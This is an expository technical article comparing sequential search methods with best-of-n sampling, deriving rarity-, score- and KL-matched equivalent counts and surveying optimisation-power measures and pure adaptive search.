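# Converting sequential search budgets into equivalent best-of-n sample counts

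## What best-of-n does and what it means to match it

Best-of-n sampling runs a random process n times, scores every result and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers often use it with language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to learned probabilities. Such a model will usually answer the same question differently on a second try, so a developer can collect 64 answers, rate them with another program and show the user only the top-rated one. Some authors call the method rejection sampling or reranking. It is crude but competes well with more sophisticated methods. In OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao report that the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, beat a version of the model that OpenAI had tuned by reinforcement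 learning. They suspect that part of the reason was that the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

The *base distribution* is the distribution the independent samples come from, such as a language model's answers to one fixed prompt. The *score* is the number used to rank the candidates. It may measure the actual goal, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a stand-in for it, such as the rating from a *reward model*, a model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

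Best-of-n draws each sample independently, whereas in *sequential search* later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones. Beam search extends several partial answers side by side, scores them after each step, and keeps only the most promising. Tree search also extends partial answers, but it can return to an earlier branching point and explore the high-scoring branches further. Evolutionary search starts from complete candidates, makes altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats this over many generations.

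The number of candidates a sequential search has scored is therefore a poor guide to how hard it has optimised. An evolutionary run that scores a thousand candidates may find one that a billion independent samples would almost never match. Several writers have proposed comparing such searches by the number of independent samples best-of-n would need to do as well. This number is the *equivalent count*. Best-of-n is convenient for this comparison because it has one parameter, n, and its mathematics is mostly elementary. But "as well" can mean several things, and the equivalent count depends on which meaning is used.

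### How long chance takes to reach a score

Suppose a search has ended with a score of s. Write p(s), or p for short, for the *tail probability*, the chance that one sample from the base distribution scores s or better. One sample misses with probability 1 − p. Since the samples are independent, all n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that best-of-n reaches s is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), so it depends only on the product np. Drawing 1/p samples gives a chance of about 63%.

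One can also keep drawing until a sample reaches s. Let W be the average number of draws this takes. The sampler always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw fails and the sampler starts over, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse this procedure under the name rewind-and-repeat. It is about the simplest search other than best-of-n.

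Best-of-n depends only on how the score orders the candidates, not on the score's units. We can therefore replace each score with its rank, the fraction of the base distribution that lies below it. If the score is continuous and ties never happen, the rank of a single sample is uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-n takes the largest of n uniform random numbers. The largest is below a value v exactly when all n are, which has probability v^n, so its average is n/(n + 1). On average, a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the distribution therefore lies above the best of n draws. With 99 draws, for example, the best is at the 99th percentile on average.

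The same fraction, n/(n + 1), is the probability that best-of-n beats a single fresh sample when there are no ties. If we draw n + 1 samples and set one aside as the fresh sample, each is equally likely to score highest, so the one set aside wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that if a tie counts as half a win, the win rate of best-of-n never exceeds n/(n + 1). It can be well below that when the model often repeats itself.

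### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

A search changes how often different outputs appear, as well as their scores. An output's *density ratio* is its probability under the search divided by its probability under the base distribution.

For best-of-n this ratio has a hard ceiling. Take an output that the base distribution produces with probability q. Best-of-n can return it only if it turns up among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most nq. So no output becomes more than n times likelier, whatever the score rewards. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the exact value. If F is the share of the base distribution that scores at or below the output, and G the share that scores strictly below it, the density ratio is

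(F^n − G^n) / (F − G).

This expands into a sum of n terms, each between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed n. The same limit applies to classes of outputs. If one base answer in 10,000 contains a certain defect, the best of 100 answers contains it at most one time in 100, even if the defect raises an answer's score. Sequential search has no such limit based on the number of candidates it scores, because it can repeatedly build on a very unusual candidate.

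Best-of-n can make an output at most n times likelier, so if a search makes some output a million times likelier, best-of-n needs at least a million samples to reproduce that search's distribution. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger performance guarantee for best-of-n when n is at least the largest factor by which the comparison policy raises any output's probability (its largest density ratio).

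*KL divergence* reduces the density ratios to one number, the average logarithm of the ratio over the outputs that the search produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. OpenAI's post uses KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place, and gives a simple example. If a procedure draws samples until one lands in a chosen subset, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability of that subset. This is because every output in the subset becomes more likely by the same factor, one divided by that probability.

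For best-of-n with continuous scores the calculation takes two lines. An output at rank v becomes n·v^(n−1) times likelier, and the logarithm of that is ln n + (n − 1) ln v. The average of ln v, when v is the largest of n uniform numbers, is −1/n. So the KL divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or nearly ln n − 1 once n is large. One might have guessed ln n, on the grounds that best-of-n more or less picks from the top 1/n of the distribution. The missing nat is there because the cut is soft. About 37% of the time none of the n samples lands in the top 1/n, and the winner comes from lower down.

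For years researchers used this formula as if it held for every model and every score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives it in a footnote as the way to calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n analytically. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) uses it to assign 3.17 nats to a best-of-64 procedure. OpenAI's post did require that the distribution have no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. Taken literally, this condition excludes language models, because any particular answer has positive probability.

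Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the base distribution gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only when all n draws are 0, which happens with probability 2^(−n), so after a few draws it almost always returns 1. The probability of 1 starts at one half and can at most double, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula, however, gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, and it grows without limit. The win rate also approaches 75% rather than 100%, because half of all contests are ties.

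How much this matters depends on how often samples from the base distribution repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no single output has a probability above δ. For a long free-form answer, δ may be far below one in a billion, which makes the error at n = 1,000 less than 0.002 nats. The error can be larger for short factual answers. When they asked Gemma 9B, a small Google model, for the capital of France and scored each answer by its probability under the model itself, the formula was already loose at around n = 20. They also constructed a case with five possible outcomes, where the best has a probability of 10^(−4). The true KL divergence in that case levels off early and starts rising again only when n reaches about 10,000 and the best outcome begins to appear among the samples.

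*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound by a different route and states that it is exact when each output has its own score and the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. The proof starts with a continuous random variable, for which the formula is exact, and maps it onto the actual scores. This mapping may merge different values, which can make two distributions harder to tell apart but never easier, so it can lower the KL divergence but not raise it.

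### Three ways to count

Each of these facts can be run backwards. Start from what a search achieved and solve for n.

The *rarity-matched count* is 1/p(s), where s is the score the search reached and p(s) is the probability that a single draw scores at least s. It equals the expected number of independent draws needed to reach s. Calculating it requires only this one probability, and any rescaling of the score that preserves order leaves it unchanged. If a search ends at different scores on different runs, it has no single rarity-matched count until someone picks a representative score, such as the median. When p(s) is too small to observe even one success by sampling, it has to be estimated indirectly.

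The *score-matched count* is the smallest n at which best-of-n's average score equals or exceeds the search's average score. It is often the easiest count to measure, because it requires only repeated runs of both methods. Unlike the rarity-matched count, it depends on how scores are scaled. Stretching the upper end of the scale preserves every candidate's rank but shifts the averages, which can change the score-matched count.

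The count also rises steeply with the score. Mroueh proves that if the scores under the base distribution have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the average gain of best-of-n over a single sample is at most σ·√(2·KL), where the KL formula above gives an upper limit for KL. To match a search that raises the average score by five standard deviations, best-of-n therefore needs a KL of at least 12.5 nats, which takes at least about 730,000 samples. If the scores are exactly normal, about one sample in 3.5 million lies at least five standard deviations above the mean, so the rarity-matched count for a score at that level is about 3.5 million. With heavier tails, high scores are less rare, and the same gain can take fewer samples.

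The *KL-matched count* is the n at which best-of-n's KL divergence from the base distribution equals the search's. OpenAI's post reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, and that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to match that. Solving ln n − 1 = 10 gives the same answer. The hard part is usually finding the search's KL divergence, which requires the probability of each output under both the search and the base distribution. For some structured methods, such as choosing the best block of text at each step, a bound on the divergence is available instead.

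Because the formula is an upper bound on what best-of-n achieves, solving it for n gives the fewest samples that could match. The true number may be larger, or may not exist. In the two-outcome example, a search that always returns 1 has a score with a tail probability of one half, so its rarity-matched count is 2. Its KL divergence is ln 2, and treating the formula as an equality would give a KL-matched count of about 4.3. But no finite n matches it, because best-of-n always has a 2^(−n) chance of returning 0, which keeps its KL divergence below ln 2. The score-matched count doesn't exist either, for the same reason.

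### A one-in-a-million result

Now consider a well-behaved case, in which the score is continuous and a search always returns a random sample from the top millionth of the base distribution. Draw-until-success does this if its threshold is set at the top millionth. Each draw reaches the threshold with probability p = 10^(−6), so the expected wait is a million draws. If n must be fixed in advance, best-of-n needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of reaching the threshold and about 3 million for a 95% chance.

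Every output of this search is a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the search's KL divergence from the base is ln(10^6), or 13.8 nats. Best-of-n favors high-scoring outputs gradually, without a sharp cutoff, so its KL divergence is about ln(n) − 1 and reaches 13.8 nats only at about 2.7 million samples.

The n at which best-of-n matches the search's average score depends on the scale of the scores. If the score is the rank, the search averages halfway into the top millionth, with one two-millionth of the distribution above it, and best-of-n matches this average at n = 1,999,999. If the scores instead follow an exponential distribution, where scores become e times rarer with each additional unit, the averages match at an n of about 1.5 million.

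| What best-of-n has to match | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| An even chance of reaching the threshold | about 693,000 |
| The expected wait for the threshold score (rarity-matched) | 1,000,000 |
| The average score, on an exponential scale (score-matched) | about 1.5 million |
| The average score, with rank as the score (score-matched) | about 2 million |
| A KL divergence of 13.8 nats (KL-matched) | about 2.7 million |
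| A 95% chance of reaching the threshold | about 3 million |

The values in the table differ by less than a factor of five. That difference hardly matters for a quantity that people mostly quote as a power of ten, so someone who saw only this example might understandably treat the definitions as interchangeable.

The two counts agree because this search is already close to best-of-n. It favours high scores and doesn't otherwise distinguish between outputs. Most real searches are not like that. For example, a beam search with no randomness might return the same hundred-token answer every time. If each token had probability 1/2 under the language model, the whole answer had probability 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). Suppose its score is again one that a sample in a million would reach. The rarity-matched count is still a million. But the search has made one answer 10^30 times likelier, so its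 KL divergence is 69 nats, and the formula gives a KL-matched count of at least about 3 × 10^30. The KL-matched count is so much larger because the search never returns the other answers that score just as well, and it excludes them for reasons unrelated to the score.

Stiennon and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they measured real models. They compared best-of-n with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on summarising text. At the same average reward, human judges rated the two about equally, but the PPO model was farther from the starting model in KL divergence, so its KL-matched count was higher than its score-matched count. OpenAI's post warns more generally that "not all nats are equal", because best-of-n gains more per nat than reinforcement learning does while the KL divergence is small.

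## Counting random tries: Yudkowsky's measure and later proposals

The rarity-matched count is older than best-of-n on language models. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, wanted one scale for the power of anything that reaches unlikely goals, from a chess program to natural selection. His post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and a measure of how large any set of outcomes is. In a finite space, counting will do. Take every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and divide their total size by the size of the whole space. This gives a tail probability p, and the power of the process in bits is

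log₂(1/p).

With eight equally likely outcomes, a process that achieves the second-best outcome has p = 2/8, which is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky took logarithms because the probabilities get so small. For example, a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters would come nowhere near a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the bits from independent tasks. Hitting both a one-in-four target and a one-in-eight target is a one-in-32 result, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

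Yudkowsky also treated the number as a degree of surprise. The less likely an outcome would be without an optimiser, the stronger the evidence that there is one. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The comparison should be between how likely the actual outcome is with an optimiser and how likely it is without one.

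### Estimating n from several runs

In 2012, a contributor to the forum LessWrong suggested working with likelihoods directly. We suppose that a process generated N options at random and kept the best, which is the only one we see. We then find the N that makes that option most likely.

If the winner has rank v = 1 − p, the probability density of that rank under best-of-N is N·v^(N−1), the Beta(N, 1) density. For a single run, this density is highest at N = −1/ln(1 − p), which is almost exactly 1/p when p is small, so the likeliest N is the rarity-matched count. But one run gives a very imprecise estimate of N. After a one-in-a-thousand result, a 95% confidence interval for N goes from about 25 to about 3,700.

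With k runs the likeliest N is k divided by the sum of the −ln(1 − p) terms. For small p this is nearly one over the average tail probability. That is quite different from averaging the counts themselves. Take five runs of a search that end at scores with tail probabilities 10^(−2), 10^(−3), 10^(−3), 10^(−4) and 10^(−6):

| How the five runs are combined | Result | The same calculation on many runs of best-of-n, for large n |
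|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1/p | about 202,000 | infinite |
| Geometric mean of 1/p | about 4,000 | about 1.78n |
| Median of 1/p | 1,000 | about 1.44n |
| Likeliest N | about 410 | n |

The mean of 1/p is infinite even when the search is best-of-n. With continuous scores, the winner's tail probability p has density n(1 − p)^(n−1), which is close to n when p is near zero. Winners with p between 10^(−7) and 10^(−6) are therefore ten times rarer than winners with p between 10^(−6) and 10^(−5), but their 1/p is ten times larger. Each tenfold range of p near zero adds about 2.3n to the mean, and there are infinitely many such ranges. In practice, the average tends to rise as runs are added, and it depends almost entirely on the luckiest run. Without the one-in-a-million run, the average of 202,000 falls to about 3,000.

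Averaging bits gives the geometric mean. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposals in this area, defines the power of an action as the average number of bits over the outcomes it might lead to. The five runs average about 12 bits. For best-of-n itself, the average is log₂ n plus about 0.8 bits, so the overstatement is modest and easy to correct.

The likelihood estimate has the opposite weakness to the mean, because it depends mostly on the worst run. If the search had been best-of-4,000, the chance of a run ending at the 99th percentile or below would have been less than one in 10^17, so that one run greatly lowers the estimate. Without it, the estimate rises to about 1,900. But best-of-410 doesn't fit well either, since five runs of it would include a one-in-a-million result only about one time in 500. No single n describes a search this uneven, so the five probabilities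 are more informative than any average of them.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that with only a ranking of states, one can combine results across time only by picking a quantile, such as the median. A base distribution supplies probabilities, which allow other averages, but one still has to choose among them.

When scores can tie, the likelihood becomes F^N − G^N, where F is the share of the base distribution at or below the observed score and G is the share strictly below it. If the search has reached the highest possible score, F is 1 and the likelihood keeps rising with N, so there is no most likely N. The rarity-matched count can still be small. It was 2 in the earlier example with two equally likely outcomes.

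The forum contributor also considered a model in which the chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its utility. This model fails if utilities are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, because the weights no longer have a finite sum. Replacing utility with percentile rank fixes this and, for large N, gives nearly the same distribution as best-of-N.

The proposal came with a warning about layered searches. If B is roughly like taking the best of N outputs from A, and C is roughly like taking the best of M outputs from B, C may not be much like taking the best of N × M outputs from A. For true best-of-n the multiplication is exact, since (v^N)^M = v^(NM). It fails when B resembles best-of-N in only one respect. Suppose B returns an ordinary sample 99% of the time and a one-in-a-billion output the other 1%. Its median result is about as good as the best of 2, so multiplication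 would predict that the best of 300 outputs from B is roughly like the best of 600. In fact, it is a one-in-a-billion result 95% of the time. If B instead returns the same answer every time, taking the best of 300 is no better than taking one.

### Random tries at what?

The LessWrong wiki described a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million random tries to equal or beat. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what "a million random tries" meant. Yudkowsky had suggested both counting all possible outcomes equally and weighting them by their probabilities in the absence of optimisation, which can give different results.

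The choice of base distribution can affect the score more than anything the search does. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) uses a Toyota Corolla as its example. Working cars are extremely rare among all arrangements of the car's roughly 10^29 atoms. But the parts of its air conditioner fit together in only thousands of ways, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, so against that base distribution the same car scores perhaps a dozen bits. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader considered a search for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten probably makes no difference to the difficulty, but if every program counts equally, it adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

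In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a defender of the measure answered the worry that optimisation would vanish for an observer who knew everything, since nothing would surprise them. The defender treated the base distribution as the control in an experiment. If a messy room would end up tidy with probability 1/2,048 without a robot, then a robot that tidies it gets 11 bits. An experimenter could measure this by setting up the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out once. On this reading, the bits measure the difference between the two situations, so knowing in advance that the robot will succeed doesn't lower its score.

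A critic in the same discussion doubted that this settles much. If one button gives you the best world you could wish for and another gives you a taco, both are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns far more power to pressing the first. The critic thought that finding the right default distribution was most of the problem, because it already has to encode which things are easy to get in which surroundings, such as a taco being easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert.

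I think the buttons show that two base distributions are involved. The wonderful outcome is astronomically rare among worlds with no buttons, but someone pressing a button at random gets it with probability one half, which makes it worth 1 bit. Yudkowsky allowed for something like the second distribution when he suggested ranking a plan against all possible plans.

With a language model, the control is easy to run by using the same prompt with the search turned off. Yudkowsky noted that people judge solutions against a competent mind rather than random noise, which is why obvious answers don't impress them. A language model provides a similarly competent base distribution. But the equivalent count still depends on both the model and the prompt. A better prompt can make good answers more common and so lower the count, even if the search returns the same answer.

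### Result and effort

The measure scores a search's result regardless of the resources used. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by those resources and calling the result intelligence. A commenter there pointed out that without such a correction, exhaustive search usually scores highest. One reply under Armstrong's post was that time limits already affect the score, since an AI that will be destroyed in a year scores zero if its exhaustive search finds nothing by then. This works if the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

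Dividing by resources doesn't work well either. The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that it made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky agreed that it was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. It used only twice as many operations, whereas getting from 40 bits to 80 by random sampling takes about a trillion times as many tries.

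A reader named Toby raised the main objection by comparing two tasks. In the first, a program must output 10 million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the 10 million bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, yet the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the pattern at once, and that it would be harder than the second for someone trying random strings against a tester that only accepts or rejects.

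That is right about random tries, but another commenter noticed that the difficulty of a sequential search depends on the tester. Suppose the tester reports how many bits at the start of the string match the target. A search can then fix the bits one at a time and finish in about 10 million tests, while independent sampling would still need around 2^9,999,999. Partial credit makes the sequential search feasible without changing the equivalent count, so a huge count may be due more to the tester's feedback than to the search method.

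A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point by comparing two problems. The first is to find a y such that x + y equals a given number, which takes one subtraction. The second is to find values for the variables that make a logical formula true, for which no known method is fast in every case. If the two problems are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, solving each earns the same number of bits, even though a program that could always solve the second efficiently would be far more impressive than a calculator.

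The measure can also be small when the effort is enormous. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin doesn't land heads. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and surrounds a star with machinery to make sure the coin is gone.

A later proposal puts effort into the formula. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as

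K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search),

where the blind search is a random walk through the same space, under the same constraints and with the same cost for each move. Their models of an amoeba following a chemical trail and a flatworm regrowing its head put living things between two hundred and a sextillion (10^21) times ahead of blind search. They warn that K is "only as good as the null model", and that a baseline handicapped unfairly inflates it. If the blind search is independent sampling and every candidate costs the same to score, the ratio inside the logarithm is the rarity-matched count divided by the number of candidates the search scored. A search that scores a thousand candidates and finds a one-in-a-billion result has a K of 6. For anyone interested in how good a search method is, I think this ratio is more useful than the count alone.

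### How much better is better?

Armstrong also objected that rarity doesn't measure quality. A solution may be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case an AI that finds it is nothing to fear. A commenter considered this a feature, because if extra bits add almost no value, the problem has little room for improvement, and that is useful to know. Another gave an example in which values run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

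*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to include the size of the improvement in the measure. This is difficult because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences unchanged, so neither should change the answer. One attempt measures utility from the worst possible outcome and calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But this share depends on outcomes that can never happen. Adding a terrible outcome with zero probability moves the share towards the plain tail probability, which doesn't depend on the size of the improvement.

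A follow-up later in 2023 restated these goals as six conditions. The measure should vary smoothly, stay the same when utility's zero point or unit changes, equal zero when expected utility hasn't changed, rise whenever expected utility rises, and average correctly over mixtures of actions. The follow-up proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. A measure that tracks utility this closely is therefore unlikely to provide new information.

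Yudkowsky's measure violates three of the conditions. One of these failures matters for comparing searches, because average rarity and average score can rank two searches in opposite orders. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. One policy always gets the 3, and another gets the 4 half the time and the 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average utility, 3 against 2, but averages only 0.58 bits against 0.79.

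The follow-up also describes an idea from Scott Garrabrant that drops only the condition on mixtures. It scores an action by the smallest change to the default distribution that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. The change is measured by KL divergence, in the opposite direction from the one used for the KL-matched count. Changes that don't improve the result add nothing to the score, so a search gets no credit for returning one particular answer when many others would have scored as well.

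### How far selection can go

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has used the same arithmetic to argue that picking good people out of a crowd quickly reaches its limit. Requiring above-median skill in mathematics removes half the candidates, which is one bit of selection. If skills are independent, each further above-median requirement halves the remaining candidates, so finding someone who passes k bits of selection takes about 2^k tests. Testing all of the roughly 10 billion people in the world gives only about 34 bits, and requiring a one-in-a-million expert in a single field uses 20 of them.

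Training times for independent skills add rather than multiply. Finding a person who is above the median in 20 independent skills means testing about a million people, while training one person takes 20 courses, assuming the courses work. Real skills are correlated, so selection requires testing somewhat fewer people. But Wentworth replied that one can select for general ability first, and the remaining skills are then roughly independent within the selected group, so the number of people to test again grows exponentially with the number of skills.

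Best-of-n has the same limit, since a trillion samples give only about 40 bits. A sequential search can exceed it only if it can keep its earlier gains while it works on the next part, as a trainee does. Wentworth suspects that institutions mostly select people anyway because training requires a test of whether it is working, and anyone with such a test can use it to select, which is cheaper as long as they need only a few bits.

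## Pure adaptive search: an exact exponential conversion

We can calculate exactly how much *pure adaptive search*, an idealised search, gains by keeping its earlier progress. Patel, Smith and Zabinsky introduced it in the late 1980s for convex problems, in which the better-scoring region is always a single piece without dents. Zabinsky and Smith extended it in 1992 to a much wider class of problems.

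Pure adaptive search starts with one random point from the whole space, then draws each new point at random from the region that scores strictly better than the previous point. The original version draws uniformly from a region of ordinary d-dimensional space, but the argument below works for any base distribution. With a language model, each step would produce a random answer from all those that score better than the current one.

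### Random search with the waiting cut out

In a random search that draws independent samples from the same space, a sample is a *record* if it beats every sample before it. The scores of successive records have exactly the same distribution as the scores of successive steps of pure adaptive search. Yee (2003) goes through the proof in *Pure Adaptive Search in Global Optimization*, a set of slides on the 1992 paper.

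Suppose the latest record has tail probability u, and pick any higher score, with tail probability v. Each new random draw reaches the higher score with probability v. With probability 1 − u it fails to beat the record at all, and the search draws again. The chance that the next record reaches the higher score is therefore

v + (1 − u)v + (1 − u)²v + … = v/u.

Pure adaptive search draws directly from the improving region, which has size u. The part of that region at or above the higher score has size v, so the chance of landing there is again v/u. Both searches begin with an ordinary random draw and move on from any score with the same probabilities, so their whole sequences of scores have the same distribution.

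Records soon become rare because each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the nth draw is a record with probability 1/n. Godrèche and Luck (2008) add up these probabilities in *A record-driven growth process* and get an average of about ln n + 0.58 records in n draws. A million draws produce about 14 records on average, and pure adaptive search skips the other draws.

### Each step gains about one nat

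Because the chance is v/u, the ratio of the tail probability after a step to the tail probability before it is uniform between 0 and 1. After k steps, the tail probability is therefore the product of k independent uniform numbers.

Products are easier to handle as logarithms. Each step adds −ln U to ln(1/p), where U is uniform, and this amount has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The steps fall along the logarithmic scale like the clicks of a Geiger counter, at an average rate of one per nat. The number that fall short of a target with tail probability p has a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both ln(1/p). One more step reaches the target. The number of steps therefore has

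mean 1 + ln(1/p) and variance ln(1/p).

Pure adaptive search takes about 15 steps, give or take 4, to reach a one-in-a-million score. For p = 10^(−40), it takes about 93 steps, give or take 10, while independent sampling takes 10^40 draws on average.

We can also start from the number of steps and estimate the number of draws. The kth step corresponds to the kth record of a random search, which typically arrives after about e^k draws. The logarithm of the number of draws, divided by k, tends to 1 as k grows, but the number itself can still be far from e^k. *A leader-election procedure using records* (2015) gives a sharper result from Alfréd Rényi, that the logarithm is approximately normal with mean k and standard deviation √k. For 93 steps, a change of one standard deviation in the logarithm multiplies or divides the number of draws by about 15,000.

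The expected number of draws is infinite for the second record and every later one. If the first sample has tail probability u, beating it takes 1/u draws on average, and the average of 1/u over u from 0 to 1 diverges. So e^k is a typical number of draws, not the mean. Krug notes in *Records in a changing world* that the record before a late one came, on average, about halfway through the sequence up to that point, even though the expected time of the next record is infinite. For a fixed target score that each draw reaches with probability p, the expected wait is finite and equals exactly 1/p.

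The choice of what to match also matters more than it did for the search that always landed in the top millionth. For continuous scores, 93 steps of pure adaptive search give these equivalent counts:

| What best-of-n has to match | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| The average score, with rank as the score (score-matched) | about 10^28 |
| The KL divergence, 89.3 nats (KL-matched) | about 1.7 × 10^39 |
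| The average score, on an exponential scale (score-matched) | about 1.4 × 10^40 |
| The expected wait for the median score (rarity-matched) | about 1.8 × 10^40 |

The first count is so much lower because each step multiplies the share of the distribution above the current point by a uniform random number, which averages one half. After 93 steps the average share is 2^(−93), and best-of-n leaves the same average share when n = 2^93 − 1. Nearly all of that average comes from very slow runs, which make up fewer than one in 100,000. An experimenter with a few hundred runs would probably never see one, and would estimate a much higher count. On the exponential scale, a slow run scores only a few points lower, so it has little effect on the average.

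The other three counts are within a factor of about ten of each other. Pure adaptive search favours outputs only for their scores, so it doesn't have the enormous KL divergence of the beam search that returned the same answer every time.

### Why dimension matters so little

Zabinsky and Smith studied problems with many dimensions, where random search does badly. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance (the *Lipschitz condition*), and the search space is a convex region with d dimensions and diameter D. The goal is to get within ε of the best score.

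Shrink the whole region towards its best point until it is ε/(LD) times its original width. Since the region is convex, the shrunken copy fits inside it. Every point in the copy is within a distance ε/L of the best point and so scores within ε of the maximum. The copy takes up a fraction (ε/(LD))^d of the volume, so p is at least that large. Random search therefore needs at most (LD/ε)^d draws on average, and pure adaptive search needs at most

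1 + d·ln(LD/ε) steps.

If LD/ε is 100, the limits are 10^20 draws and 47 steps in ten dimensions, and 10^40 draws and 93 steps in twenty. Yee ends the slides by asking whether this is too good to be true.

### What a step costs

The obvious way to draw from the improving region is to sample the whole space and discard every draw that doesn't improve the score. If the current score has tail probability u, this takes 1/u draws on average, and the discarded draws are the same ones that random search would have made. Reaching a one-in-10^40 score still takes 10^40 draws on average, and the 93 steps are the draws that set a new best score. This search scores zero on Chis-Ciure and Levin's scale of search efficiency. Pure adaptive search saves computation only if some other method can sample the improving region more efficiently.

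Counting steps can leave out much of the difficulty of a search, as an example in Yee's slides shows. The goal is to find the lowest point of a landscape that is flat except for one small dip. If the landscape fills a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and the dip fills a ball of radius 0.1, a random point lands in the dip with probability 0.1^d. In 40 dimensions, that is 10^(−40). Yet pure adaptive search reaches the dip by its second step, since the only points strictly better than the flat part are in the dip. A real search would have to find the dip without any information from the flat part about where it is.

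If the search also accepts equally good points, it can draw any point in the ball while it is on the flat part, so it needs about 10^40 steps, just like random search. All-or-nothing scoring of a sentence creates the same kind of landscape.

In *Pure adaptive search for finite global optimization*, Zabinsky, Wood and colleagues (1995) analyze both versions for problems with finitely many candidates. With strict improvement, the average number of steps to the best score is at most 1 + ln(1/p), and it can be much smaller when many candidates share the same score. Many hard combinatorial problems have roughly 2^100 candidates but only 100 different scores, so strict improvement takes at most 100 steps. The version that accepts ties is closer to practical algorithms, but it can be slow when one score is far more common than the next better one.

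Their formulas also show how much intermediate scores help. Suppose there are 41 possible scores, each ten times rarer than the one below. Random search needs about 10^40 draws to find the best score, while pure adaptive search needs about 37 steps if it requires strict improvement and about 362 if it accepts ties. The best score is about as rare as the dip, but even the tie-accepting version can climb to it one level at a time. Each of its steps still requires a sample from the region at or above the current level, which is no easier to get than before.

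Knowledge of the landscape lets a search score fewer points. In *A Ranking Approach to Global Optimization*, Malherbe and Vayatis (2016) analyse an algorithm that starts with a set of possible rankings of all the points. It proposes random points and scores one only if some ranking that fits all the scores so far would make it at least as good as the current best. The algorithm is the same as random search if the set contains every continuous ranking, because it then can't rule out any point, and the same as pure adaptive search if the set contains only the true ranking.

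For suitably regular functions without flat parts, the distance to the best point after n scored candidates shrinks like n^(−1/d) with no knowledge of the ranking and, up to minor factors, like e^(−n/d) with full knowledge. In 20 dimensions, getting ten times closer takes 10^20 times as many scored candidates with no knowledge, but only about 46 more with full knowledge. The algorithm may still have to propose and reject an enormous number of points, because knowing the ranking only saves it from scoring them. This saves time if scoring means running a slow simulation and checking a proposal against the ranking is almost instant.

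### Walking through the improving region

For convex problems, a search can avoid most of the rejected proposals too. *Implementing pure adaptive search for global optimization using Markov chain sampling* (Reaume, Romeijn and Smith, 1999) uses a random walk that stays inside the improving region. At each step, the walk picks a random point in a small ball around its current position. It moves there if the point is in the region and otherwise stays put. After enough steps, its position is almost uniformly distributed over the region, whatever its starting point.

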